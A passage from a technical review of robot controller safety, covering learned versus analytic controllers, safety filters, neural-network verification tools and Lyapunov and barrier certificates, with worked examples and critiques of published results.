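The network finished faster than the predictive controller it had copied, for two reasons. First, the predictive controller sometimes needed more than twice its 50-millisecond interval to compute a command, so the command arrived late. A faster computer would shrink this advantage. Second, the network learned from a version of the controller that could plan with the person's recorded future movements, which are unavailable in real use.

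The network also exceeded the rule's speed limit 33% of the time in one run from the main test, even though its teacher obeyed the limit and training had brought the network's commands close to the teacher's. Squared error treats a command slightly above the limit the same as one equally far below it.

The safety filter replaces the network's command with the closest one that satisfies the rule. Standing still always satisfies the rule, so the filter can always find a safe command. The filter reduced the network's time saving of 3.6 seconds by 0.7 seconds. It doesn't guarantee that the arm will finish its task. Networks trained only on the teacher's motions sometimes failed to reach the target with the filter on, probably because it steered the arm into positions missing from their training.

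### Distribution shift and rare harm

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a network was trained on and those it meets in use. On the UR5, the person's position changed, and in another test by Kunapuli and colleagues, the physics did. They trained one network on drones whose motors respond instantly and flew it with realistic motor delays and limits. Its position error was 85.6 cm, compared with 16.4 cm for a network trained with realistic motors. The first network had probably learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which real motors can't follow. Tuning the geometric controller without realistic motors raised its error much less, from 18.3 cm to 23.4 cm.

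Contact with people and objects makes shift harder to handle. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, note that forces and motion change abruptly when contact begins or an object starts to slide. They also report that data on failures and near misses are scarce, so a network gets little training on the situations that matter most for safety.

An average success rate is weak evidence about rare injuries. If 1,000 independent trials produce no injury, the true rate could still be 0.3% per trial, because a robot with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without one. At that rate, an arm that repeats its task 1,000 times a day would cause about three injuries a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without an injury, and those trials must resemble real use.

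Averages can also hide large errors in an analytic controller. On the plain drone, the geometric controller's errors had a standard deviation of 20 cm, larger than their mean of 15.8 cm, which suggests a few very bad flights. The network's standard deviation was 5 cm. An engineer who cares about the worst flights would prefer the network in that test, although neither standard deviation sets an upper limit on a controller's error.

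### Networks that conserve energy by design

Engineers can build some laws of physics into a network's structure, so that they hold for any weights. A Hamiltonian neural network takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs one number, the energy E. The motion then follows from the slopes of E:

rate of change of q = ∂E/∂p

rate of change of p = −∂E/∂q

The energy changes at the rate (∂E/∂q)·(∂E/∂p) − (∂E/∂p)·(∂E/∂q), which is always zero. An ordinary network does not guarantee that energy stays constant. If it overstates the energy by 1% at each step, the predicted energy is 64% too high after 50 steps, or one second at a typical control rate.

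A real arm has motors and friction, so engineers add the motor torque τ and a friction torque −d·v to the second equation, where v is the joint's speed and d is a positive coefficient. The energy then changes at the rate τ·v − d·v², so the model cannot gain energy faster than the motors supply it. Lagrangian neural networks apply the same idea to kinetic and potential energy. Lee and colleagues used this type of network to predict the motion of an arm with an unknown box.

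The structure guarantees that the model conserves some energy, but this may not be the arm's true energy. For example, a network that has learned the energy of an arm holding a 5 kg box will still conserve that learned energy perfectly when the arm holds a 3 kg box.

Physics-informed neural networks are trained with a penalty for violating the equations of motion, which makes violations smaller on the training data but doesn't rule them out. Cirrincione and Fagiolini cite a study in which reinforcement learning converged three times faster with such a penalty in the reward.

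### Residual networks

A residual network adds a correction to an analytic model or controller. It has less to learn than a network that works alone, and engineers can cap its output. Suppose the one-joint arm from the section on adaptive control (K = 20, λ = 5) has an exact model of its payload and starts on its path. If a residual network can add at most 1 newton-metre, the sliding variable s can't exceed 1/20 = 0.05 rad/s, so the payload stays within 5 mm of its path whatever the network's weights are. With a cap of 10 newton-metres, the bound is 5 cm. A lower cap gives a tighter bound but limits how much friction the network can correct.

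*Residual MPC* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with predictive control. The most detailed recent study of a residual network on an adaptive arm controller is by Cirrincione and Fagiolini, who added three learned parts to the Slotine-Li controller:

- a network that adds up to 10 newton-metres to each joint's torque, trained by reinforcement learning
- a learned Lyapunov function V, computed as xᵀ·(L·Lᵀ + εI)·x, where x is the state, L is a matrix that a network outputs and ε is a small positive number, so V is positive everywhere except at x = 0
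- a physics-informed network that estimates effects missing from the equations

A filter then adjusts each torque so that V falls at a chosen rate α. The rate of change of V is a + b·τ, where τ is the torque, so a short formula gives the smallest adjustment that meets the requirement. For one joint, the adjustment is the amount by which V's rate of change misses the requirement, divided by the size of b.

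### What the 41% and 24% mean

The main tests used a simulated arm with two joints, payloads of 0 to 1.5 kg, and either normal friction or friction five times as strong. With a 0.4 kg payload, the typical tracking error fell from 0.417 to 0.247 rad (41%) under normal friction and from 0.398 to 0.304 rad (24%) under strong friction. Cirrincione and Fagiolini switched parts off and found that the residual network alone reduced the error by 5% under normal friction and 18% under strong friction. Most of the gain under normal friction came from filtering with the learned Lyapunov function instead of the analytic one, and the physics-informed network made almost no difference.

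These gains don't extend to most other payloads. A separate evaluation covered eight payloads at both friction levels, and the learned controller was better in three of the 16 combinations. With payloads of 0.8 kg or more, it was 23% to 39% worse. With no payload and normal friction, its error was 22 rad, more than three full turns, against 0.5 rad for the original controller. For 0.2 kg under strong friction, the paper's text reports a 32% improvement, but its table shows an error more than twice the baseline's.

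The paper describes 0.4 kg as the centre of the training distribution, but the five payloads around which training was organised average 0.74 kg. An earlier version of the controller, trained on payloads up to 0.8 kg, performed best with no payload. So the payload at which such a controller performs best seems to depend on details of its training that are hard to predict.

The baseline was also weak. The desired path swings the joints by 0.5 and 0.4 rad. An arm held still at the centre of these swings would have a typical error of about 0.32 rad per joint, or 0.45 rad for both combined. The original controller's 0.417 rad is hardly better, although the controller is proven to bring the error to zero when friction fits the model. Better tuning might have removed much of the gap, as it did for the drones.

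Training a network without the underlying Slotine-Li controller failed within ten episodes, which supports the residual design. The study's seven-joint test, on a simulated Franka Panda with payloads up to 5 kg, also supports it, but only by showing that training can remain stable. The learned system had an error of 0.165 rad, compared with 0.162 rad for an analytic controller that used the simulated arm's exact equations. The residual network had almost nothing to correct, and its torques stayed below 1.4% of the arm's capacity.

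The seven-joint test also revealed a problem with warm starts, which engineers often use to save time by continuing from an earlier training run. When Cirrincione and Fagiolini warm-started training with nine variants of the reward and test conditions, the error stayed between 0.178 and 0.186 rad and the filter intervened about 70% of the time. The reward that had produced an error of 0.165 rad when trained from scratch, with the filter active 36% of the time, gave 0.178 rad after a warm start. The learned Lyapunov function had adapted to the old policy, so the filter kept blocking departures from it. The researchers advise retraining from scratch whenever the reward or task changes.

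### Which of the guarantees hold

Cirrincione and Fagiolini proved that the filter can always find a suitable torque if and only if V already falls fast enough on its own wherever b is zero, since torque has no effect on V there. This condition has to be checked for each trained network. Where b is close to zero but not exactly zero, the filter can make very large changes to the torque. If the requirement is missed by 0.1 and b is 0.001, for example, it changes the torque by 100 newton-metres. The researchers attribute the failure without a payload partly to this effect.

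Their stability theorem guarantees that V shrinks exponentially if the condition holds, the model is exact and the arm stays within the region studied. However, x contains both the joint angles and the tracking errors, and V reaches zero only when all of them do. An arm following a moving path can't keep both its angles and its tracking errors at zero. The theorem's conditions must therefore fail at some point on the swinging paths used in the two-joint tests.

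A second theorem allows for model error by making the filter stricter. The extra margin is the largest slope of V times the largest model error. The reported slope is up to about 600, so the margin of 0.5 used in the tests would cover a model error of only 0.0008. Even this margin made tracking 6% worse than the baseline under normal friction and 13% worse under strong friction. The 41% and 24% improvements came from a version with no margin, which this theorem doesn't cover.

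A third theorem shows that training converges, but only for a simplified algorithm that lacks several features of the one actually used. The last guarantee uses random samples to bound how badly V can violate its condition anywhere in the region, and it holds with a chosen probability. The sampling term in the bound shrinks as N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of state variables. Halving this term takes 4,096 times as many samples for the two-joint arm, which has 10 state variables, and about 137 billion times as many for the seven-joint arm, which has 35. Cirrincione and Fagiolini acknowledge that the bound is vacuous above ten dimensions.

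## Proving bounds on a trained neural network in the control loop

Cirrincione and Fagiolini checked their learned Lyapunov function at random points, and the resulting guarantee became useless above ten dimensions. Neural-network verifiers take a box of inputs (a range for each input) and compute limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the box, not just at sampled points.

### Bounding a two-unit network

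Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. Let x be the distance in metres from the arm's hand to its target, negative if the hand has passed the target, and let u be the commanded approach speed in m/s. When x is negative, u is 0. Between 0 and 1 m, u equals x, and beyond 1 m it stays at 1. For x from −1 to 2, the true range of u is therefore 0 to 1. Nobody can work out the range of a network with thousands of units this way, so software needs a mechanical procedure.

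Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are valid but three times as far apart as the true ones. An output of 2 would require x = 2 in one unit and x ≤ 1 in the other, which interval arithmetic allows because it doesn't record that both units receive the same x.

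Linear relaxation does record it, by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. If a unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h, then ReLU(z) lies below the line h·(z − l)/(h − l) and above the line α·z, for any α between 0 and 1. So ReLU(x) is at most 2(x + 1)/3. With α = 2/3, ReLU(x − 1) is at least 2(x − 1)/3. Subtracting gives

u ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − 2(x − 1)/3 = 4/3

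The x terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The same steps with α = 1/3 give a lower limit of −1/3. With α = 0, the upper limit would go back to 2.

The remaining excess disappears if the software cuts the box at 0 and 1, where the units switch on. From −1 to 0 both units are off, so u = 0. From 0 to 1 only the first is on, so u = x. From 1 to 2 both are on, so u = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together the pieces give the true range, 0 to 1. The software has to combine cutting with this algebra, because interval arithmetic still gives 0 to 2 on the last piece.

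### Branch-and-bound in α,β-CROWN

Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, carries out these steps for large networks. It works backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the units in the last layer. To find a lower limit, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. This turns the output into a weighted sum of the layer before, and the verifier repeats the replacement until only the inputs remain:

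output ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box

The right-hand side is smallest at a corner of the box. The verifier finds that corner by taking the low end of each input's range where the coefficient is positive and the high end where it is negative. The whole pass takes about as much computation as one gradient during training. The lines for each unit depend on the range of that unit's input, so the verifier first applies the same procedure to the earlier layers.

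Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the small network never commands more than 1.2 m/s. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient from many starting points, and finds none. A single bounding pass then gives an upper bound of 4/3, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier therefore uses branch-and-bound, cutting the box in half at x = 0.5 and bounding each half separately. The upper bounds are now 0.5 and 1, both below 1.2, so the property is proved.

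With several inputs, the verifier has to choose which one to cut. A common rule is to cut the input whose coefficient in a, multiplied by the width of its range, is largest. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at the same time. The search ends when every piece is proved or a counterexample turns up. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown", and the network may still be safe.

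The verifier accepts any formula built from operations it supports, including products, divisions and sines, so engineers can combine a network with a robot's equations in one formula. They also use the verifier to check Lyapunov and barrier conditions.

### Exact solvers and the worst case

Exact solvers represent the network without relaxing it. Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU unit a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is a set of linear equations. The small network has four on-off patterns, one of which is impossible because the second unit can't be on while the first is off. A network with 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷.

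A good solver rules out most patterns in large groups. Still, deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a linear limit on a box is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Li and colleagues add that exact solvers make little use of graphics cards, and that mixed-integer programming suits only relatively shallow networks with ReLU-type units. SMT solvers, which are also exact, combine logic with arithmetic and accept more kinds of functions, but they too scale poorly.

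Branch-and-bound saves time when loose limits are enough to prove the property. Otherwise, the number of pieces grows quickly. Dividing the range of each of the arm's 14 state variables into halves gives 16,384 pieces, and dividing it into quarters gives 268 million.

### Following the hand step by step

A limit on the command does not yet show where the hand will go. For that, the verifier has to combine the network with the motion of the robot. If the hand follows its commands exactly in steps of 0.2 seconds, then

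x(next) = x − 0.2·u

Between 0 and 1 m the command equals the distance, so x(next) = 0.8x, the same loop as in the first section. Suppose the hand starts between 0.5 and 1 m from the target. A simple tool computes the range of u at each step, then subtracts the two ranges as if x and u were unrelated:

| Steps | True range of x | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 1.00 m | 0.50 to 1.00 m |
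| 1 | 0.40 to 0.80 m | 0.30 to 0.90 m |
| 2 | 0.32 to 0.64 m | 0.12 to 0.84 m |
| 3 | 0.26 to 0.51 m | −0.05 to 0.82 m |

The true range shrinks by a fifth at each step, while the computed one grows by a fifth. After three steps, the computed range is 3.4 times as wide as the true one and reaches 5 cm past the target. If a worker's hand rests 3 cm behind the target, the tool can't rule out a collision, although none is possible. The computed range is too wide because the tool ignores that large commands occur only at large distances. A better network verifier would not help, because the tool already had the exact range of u at almost every step.

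The remedy is to carry the line u = x into the equation of motion instead of just its end points. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, built a tool that does this. It describes each reachable set as

c + A·z, plus an error interval

where c is the centre, z stands for the uncertainty in the starting state and the matrix A records how each state variable depends on it. The tool alternates between two tasks. It bounds the network's command with straight lines, then holds that command constant while it follows the robot's differential equations, in small time steps, until the next command is due.

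Shen and Chou compared their method with an interval-based tool on the equations of a drone. The interval tool ran slightly faster, but in up to 95% of cases its ranges grew to infinity.

Straight lines can't follow curved motion exactly, so the error interval still grows over time. For a simulated drone with a neural controller, the median computed set had 1.9 times the volume of a set found by sampling. Over a period five times as long, the ratio was 18.6. These ratios exclude runs in which the computed set became infinitely large. When the researchers split the starting ranges of the drone's three tilt and heading angles to make eight pieces, the ratio for the longer period fell to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets fell from 42% to 24%. Sampling finds only some of the states that the drone can reach, so the true excess is somewhat smaller than these ratios suggest.

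Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Shen and Chou added the size of the reachable set to the training loss. The resulting controllers had much tighter reachable sets and tracked their targets only slightly less accurately.

### Why a neural controller still needs an analytic model

The bound on u holds for any robot, but whether a command is safe depends on how the robot responds to it. If a software fault held each command for 1.5 seconds instead of 0.2, a hand starting 1 m away would pass the target by half a metre, even though u stayed between 0 and 1.

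A physics simulator cannot replace the equations in the proof because it computes one motion at a time. The proof requires limits that hold for every motion starting in the box, and the verifier derives them from the equations term by term. Equations also let engineers account for uncertainty. If the hand moves between 0.15 and 0.25 times the command at each step, depending on the payload, then x(next) lies between 0.75x and 0.85x, so the hand still approaches the target without passing it.

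A neural model of the robot is also a formula, so a verifier can use it. Shen and Chou did so for a task in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block, and they note that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics. To extend such a guarantee to the real robot, engineers must add a bound on the model's error, which raises the difficulties described earlier.

### How large a system the tools can handle

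Researchers compare these tools in yearly competitions. VNN-COMP tests verifiers on networks alone, while the ARCH competition has a category for networks that control a physical system. A verifier that does well on networks alone may not do well on these systems, because it must also handle the physics and the growth of the reachable set.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) verified a neural-network controller for a simulated rover that drives past an obstacle at 1 m/s. The rover's state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units and was trained to imitate a predictive controller. The rover's position estimate may be wrong by up to 0.5 m along each axis, and its heading estimate by up to 0.1 rad.

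The method divides the state space into a grid of a million points. α,β-CROWN bounds the command at each point, and a solver then works backward from the obstacle to find the states from which the rover could hit it. Together, the steps took about 27 seconds on one graphics card. NNV 2.0, an established tool that propagates sets instead, took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. For a period of half a second, NNV 2.0's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's, and for 2.5 seconds it was 3.2 times as large.

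The grid made the result tighter, but it limits the method to small systems, because a grid over the arm's 14 state variables would again have far too many points.

Lin and colleagues also compared their analysis with random testing on the predictive controller that the network had imitated. They simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point, with random errors in the estimated state. The tests missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found, because a collision from those states requires a sequence of errors that random sampling rarely produces.

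Methods that don't use a grid can handle more variables. Shen and Chou computed two seconds of motion for six linked drones, with 72 state variables, in 0.2 seconds. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones. For a ten-joint arm moving in a plane, with 40 state variables, one second of motion took 0.05 seconds to compute. The computed range of the hand's position was 75% wider than the sampled range in one direction and 96% wider in the other. Splitting the box of starting states into 512 pieces reduced the excess to 53% and 44% and raised the computing time to 0.39 seconds. These two tests measure how the method copes with many variables, but the neural controllers in the study steered smaller systems, including a single drone with 12 state variables.

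Shen and Chou list motion with frequent contact and long time periods as open problems for their tool. The difficulty with contact limits the tool's use for power and force limiting, where the safety argument has to cover the robot touching a person.

### Camera-driven policies

The rover's network has about 17,000 weights and three inputs. A robot policy with three billion weights is about 175,000 times as large, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Splitting the range of each of those numbers even once would create far too many regions to check.

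A closed-loop proof must also cover every image the camera could produce in a given state. No equation describes all possible images of a bench, a worker and a box in changing light, and faster computers would not remove this obstacle.

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of an aircraft that follows the centreline of a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering commands. They measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and assumed that future errors would stay within a chosen limit, rather than verifying the network itself. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the limit covers 99.68% of the test errors. The proof failed when the limit covered 99.7%, although other gains in the steering formula were still safe.

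The analysis is conservative in assuming the worst permitted error at every instant, but it excludes the largest errors and depends on the real runway looking like the simulated one. Near a robot, a worker in unfamiliar clothing could likewise cause a larger error than any in the test images.

For policies of this size, engineers can still use falsification, which means searching for a case in which the robot breaks a rule. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish it from verification because a search that finds no failure does not guarantee that none exists.

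### A proof with no time limit

Reachable sets cover only a fixed period. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses induction to prove safety for a trip of any length. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

They start from an analytic control envelope, a rule that determines which commands are allowed in each state. Their introductory example is a car at position p that can set its velocity v directly. It must keep p above zero and chooses a new velocity at least every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which

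p + T·v > 0

At p = 1 m with T = 0.5 seconds, the car may move backward at any speed below 2 m/s. Any allowed velocity keeps p positive until the next decision, when the same rule applies again, so p stays positive forever.

The full study concerns two cars in one lane. The rule for the car behind assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as possible at any moment. Suppose both cars are 5 m long and drive at 20 m/s. If the front car can brake at 5 m/s² and the car behind can rely on only 4 m/s², the front car needs 40 m to stop and the car behind needs 50 m. Their centres must therefore be more than 15 m apart, or a crash may be unavoidable. If the car behind makes a decision every second, it may keep its speed only when the distance exceeds 35 m, because it travels another 20 m before it can start to brake. To accelerate at 5 m/s² until the next decision, it needs a distance of about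 66 m.

KeYmaera X checked the main proof for the car behind in about 15 seconds. The proof covers all values of the constants at once and allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within their limits during the trip.

As in *Vancomycert*, this guarantee holds for a neural controller if it chooses an allowed action in every state that the proof covers. The verifier only has to check a single decision, so it doesn't have to track a reachable set over time. But the rule contains squared speeds and several alternative cases, which most network verifiers don't support, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, a tool from their own group that supports both.

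The researchers tested two networks that could brake, hold their speed or accelerate, and both failed. For the first, NCubeV took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose a forbidden action. The researchers simulated drives from these regions and observed 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. The network's training had rarely included a car that braked hard.

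The researchers then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where other cars often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test drives behind a braking car, but NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Drives started in those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. In 40 of these, the simulated car crashed even when it braked at once, which the proof rules out. They traced those 40 to the simulator's coarse time steps. The other crashes came from real errors that the 1,000 test drives had not revealed.

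The study also shows that a proof's assumptions can fail to match the system. In the simulator's default settings, the "brake" command lowers the car's target speed by 5 m/s. If a car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car still speeds up. The proof assumes that braking slows the car, so the researchers had to train networks whose commands set the acceleration directly.

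The envelope is also useful for a network that fails verification. When software replaced the first network's forbidden actions during the drive, the crash rate behind a braking car fell from 99.6% to zero in 1,000 runs.

Applying this approach to the arm at the bench would require an envelope that covers seven joints, an uncertain payload and a person who can approach from any side. Proving such an envelope is much harder than proving one for two cars in a lane, and people would have to finish the proof before a verifier could check any network against the envelope.

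### Staying close to a trusted model

Engineers sometimes have a simple model that behaves the way they want the robot to. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) bounds how far a robot with a neural controller can deviate from such a reference model. The method applies to an already trained network and doesn't change it. The reference model must be linear and start from the same known state as the robot.

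The method subtracts the reference's equations from the robot's, which leaves equations for the deviation. Their nonlinear parts are hard to analyse exactly, so the method replaces each with limits on its value. In a one-joint arm, for example, the torque from gravity depends on sin θ, where θ is the joint angle, while the reference uses θ itself. For angles up to 90 degrees, the difference θ − sin θ has the same sign as θ and is at most 0.364 times its size. The method bounds the network's training error in a similar way. An optimiser then searches for a Lyapunov-like function that limits the deviation for every system within these limits, including ones with delays or other effects that the model leaves out.

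Zenati and Aouf report a bound of 0.04009 for a simulated one-joint arm whose controller had 13 hidden neurons. This means the deviation's size must stay below about 4% of the combined size of the commanded angle and the reference's angle. Size here is a measure of the whole signal, computed by squaring the signal, adding it up over time and taking the square root.

Such a bound allows short, large deviations. Suppose the command and the reference's angle both have size 1, as they would if each stayed at 0.5 rad for four seconds and then returned to zero. The deviation's size is then at most 0.057. An error of 0.057 rad lasting one second would meet this limit, but so would an error of 0.18 rad lasting a tenth of a second, which would move the hand by 9 cm on a forearm half a metre long. The limit also grows with the length of the task, and there is no limit for a command that never returns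 to zero. Zenati and Aouf therefore prove a separate theorem that limits the largest deviation at any instant, which is more relevant to a person standing nearby.

The numbers published for the one-joint arm are inconsistent. In the paper's equations, gravity pulls the arm back toward its resting position with a strength of 10 per radian, but the network's reported slopes imply that the network pushes it away with a strength of 11.2 per radian. Because the push is stronger, a small nudge would drive the arm away from rest while the reference model returned to it, and no bound of this kind could hold. Either the slopes or the 4% figure must be wrong.

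## Lyapunov and barrier certificates for analytic and neural controllers

People had to write the safety rule for the two cars in one lane. A Lyapunov or barrier certificate also holds for unlimited time, but software can search for one. With an analytic controller, engineers can restrict the equations in advance so that a known function is certain to meet the certificate's condition. With a neural controller, they usually train a candidate function together with the controller and then try to prove that the function meets the condition.

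### Learning a velocity for every position

Researchers have studied analytic certificates closely for motions that a person teaches by hand. The person guides the arm through a task a few times while the robot records positions and velocities. Software then fits a function f that assigns a velocity to every position x of the hand:

rate of change of x = f(x)

A low-level controller turns the velocity into torques. If someone pushes the arm aside or moves the target, f already gives a velocity for the new position, so the robot doesn't need a new plan.

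A few recordings cover little of the workspace, and elsewhere a fitted f can be badly wrong. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, used three standard regression methods to fit f to three demonstrations of a planar motion. Away from the demonstrations, the hand would stop in the wrong place or, with one method, sometimes move away and never return. Their method, the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems (SEDS), prevents both failures by restricting the parameters of f.

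SEDS uses a Gaussian mixture, a small number of bell-shaped curves fitted to the recorded positions and velocities. Each curve supplies a linear rule, and f blends the rules:

f(x) = γ₁(x)·(A₁·x + b₁) + γ₂(x)·(A₂·x + b₂) + …

The weights γ are positive, add up to one, and depend on which curves lie near x. With the target at x = 0, SEDS requires every b to be zero, so that the hand stops at the target. It also requires every matrix A + Aᵀ to be negative definite, which means that xᵀ·A·x is negative for every x except zero.

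The proof takes one step. Let V be half the squared distance to the target, ½·xᵀ·x. Its rate of change is xᵀ·f(x), or

γ₁(x)·xᵀ·A₁·x + γ₂(x)·xᵀ·A₂·x + …

Each term is a positive weight times a negative number, so V falls everywhere except at the target. The hand therefore reaches the target from any starting point.

It would not be enough for each linear rule to be stable by itself. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard give an example with the matrices

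A₁ = [−1 −10; 1 −1] and A₂ = [−1 1; −10 −1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Under either rule alone, the hand spirals into the target. An equal blend of the two has the matrix [−1 −4.5; −4.5 −1], which pushes the hand outward along one diagonal at a rate of 3.5 per second. An error of 1 cm in that direction grows to 33 cm in one second. The SEDS constraint excludes both matrices, because A₁ + A₁ᵀ and A₂ + A₂ᵀ each have a positive eigenvalue.

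In one test, an industrial Katana arm learned from six demonstrations to put small blocks into a container. Its model had six Gaussians and, by the paper's formula, 150 parameters. When the researchers moved the target during the motion, the hand changed course immediately. The theorem covers only the commanded velocity, and Khansari-Zadeh and Billard assume that the low-level controller keeps the arm's response bounded.

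### The accuracy that stability constraints cost

Because V is the squared distance, SEDS can only produce motions in which the hand gets closer to the target at every moment. Suppose a demonstrator moves the hand around a fixture, from 20 cm right of the target and 10 cm above it to 25 cm right and 5 cm above. The distance to the target rises from 22.4 to 25.5 cm, so SEDS can't reproduce this movement, however many Gaussians it uses. *Generation of Conservative Dynamical Systems Based on Stiffness Encoding* (2024) describes the same limit, and *Fusion Dynamical Systems with Machine Learning in Imitation Learning* (2024) reports that accuracy and stability conflict most in motions that curve sharply or move away from the target. *Learning from Demonstration with Implicit Nonlinear Dynamics Models* (2024) reports that SEDS distorts the handwritten letters S and W.

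The average loss of accuracy can still be small. On 20 handwriting motions, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard found SEDS about as accurate as two regression methods without a stability guarantee. Only Gaussian process regression, which keeps all the recorded data, was clearly more accurate. They acknowledge that their stability conditions might be too strict for some complex motions.

A more flexible Lyapunov function relaxes the limit. *A Physically-Consistent Bayesian Non-Parametric Mixture Model for Dynamical System Learning* (Figueroa and Billard, 2018) introduced LPV-DS, a linear parameter-varying method. It keeps the blend of linear rules but uses V = xᵀ·P·x, where P is a positive definite matrix that the software also learns. Each rule's matrix A must now make Aᵀ·P + P·A negative definite.

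For the movement around the fixture, let x be the horizontal distance from the target and y the vertical one, and take V = x² + 9y². V falls from 400 + 900 = 1,300 to 625 + 225 = 850, so the new condition permits the movement. The hand may now move away from the target horizontally if it moves close enough vertically to compensate. But V is still shaped like a single stretched bowl, so the condition can still exclude motions with several detours in different directions.

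The added flexibility makes training harder because the condition multiplies two unknown matrices, A and P. The optimisation problem is therefore no longer convex, and solvers can fail. Agrawal, Kussaba and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Learning of High-Dimensional Demonstrations*, tried LPV-DS on two motions of a seven-joint arm, and the solver found no solution for either. They then split each motion into smaller subsystems, using one per joint for the first motion. Each subsystem gets its own quadratic function, and a final step looks for positive weights that make the weighted sum of these functions a Lyapunov function for the whole arm.

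This took 101 seconds for the first motion and 146 for the second. SNDS, which represents the motion with neural networks, took 72 seconds on the first motion, with a somewhat larger squared error (3.39 against 2.76). On the second, it took 560 seconds and its squared error was 7.00 against 0.37. The comparison covers only two motions, both in simulation, so it can't show which approach is better in general, but it does show that analytic models with certificates can handle all seven joints.

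### Polynomials and sums of squares

Other researchers write f as a polynomial. *Learning Lyapunov-Stable Polynomial Dynamical Systems through Imitation* (2023) argues for this partly because methods based on Gaussian mixtures are vulnerable when there are few demonstrations. Polynomials also allow a different kind of proof, in which software shows that an inequality holds for all states by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which can't be negative.

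Take a hand on a line with f(x) = −x + x² − x³ and V = ½x². V falls at the rate −x·f(x), which is

x² − x³ + x⁴ = (x − ½x²)² + ¾x⁴

The right-hand side is positive for every x except zero, so the proof is complete without testing individual states. Software finds such squares by writing the polynomial as a quadratic form in x and x², here with the matrix [1 −½; −½ 1]. If that matrix has no negative eigenvalue, the polynomial is a sum of squares. For a fixed f, the search for V is convex. If the software must learn f and V together, the unknowns multiply each other again, as in LPV-DS.

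Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, also point out that high-degree polynomials cause numerical errors and that some polynomial systems that are stable everywhere have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

The equations of a robot arm also contain sines and cosines, which aren't polynomials. Lifting handles them by treating terms such as sin q and cos q as additional variables. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) computes several barrier functions in succession and counts a state as certified if at least one of them is non-negative there. With 1,000 samples for the synthesis, lifting certified over 99% of the test states for two robot models, while a baseline that represents the dynamics differently certified 97.7% and 94.4%. The solver took less than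 half a minute for each model.

### Conditions for a neural certificate

A neural controller has no parameters that engineers could constrain as simply as the matrices in SEDS. They therefore state the condition on V directly and check it over a region. For a loop that moves in discrete steps, the tutorial by Li and colleagues gives the decrease condition as

V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. The loop in the first section, which multiplied V by 0.64 at each step, meets it with κ = 0.36. In continuous time, the rate of change of V must be at most −κ·V. For a barrier function h, the condition from the first section becomes

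rate of change of h ≥ −α·h wherever h ≥ 0

for some positive α, so h can't fall at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0.

The decrease condition alone does not keep the system inside the region the engineers checked. Suppose a verifier has proved that V = x² + 9y² always falls while the hand is within 22 cm of the target both horizontally and vertically. The hand starts at (20, 10) and moves to (25, 5). V has fallen from 1,300 to 850, as the condition requires, but the hand is now outside the box, where the proof no longer applies, and it could go on to hit the wall.

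Engineers therefore also need an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. On the edge of the box, V is smallest directly to the left and right of the target, where it equals 22², or 484. A hand that starts with V below 484 cannot reach the edge, because V would have to rise and the decrease condition rules that out. The certified region is thus the ellipse x² + 9y² < 484, which covers only 26% of the box.

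In discrete time, the hand could also jump across the edge within one step and land where V is low. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, exclude this by drawing a larger box that contains every state reachable in one step. They set the limit on V to its smallest value between the two boxes. The tutorial's verifier instead checks that the next state stays inside the original box whenever V is below the chosen limit. This can certify a larger region, because the decrease condition doesn't have to hold in the corners of the box.

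### Training with counterexamples

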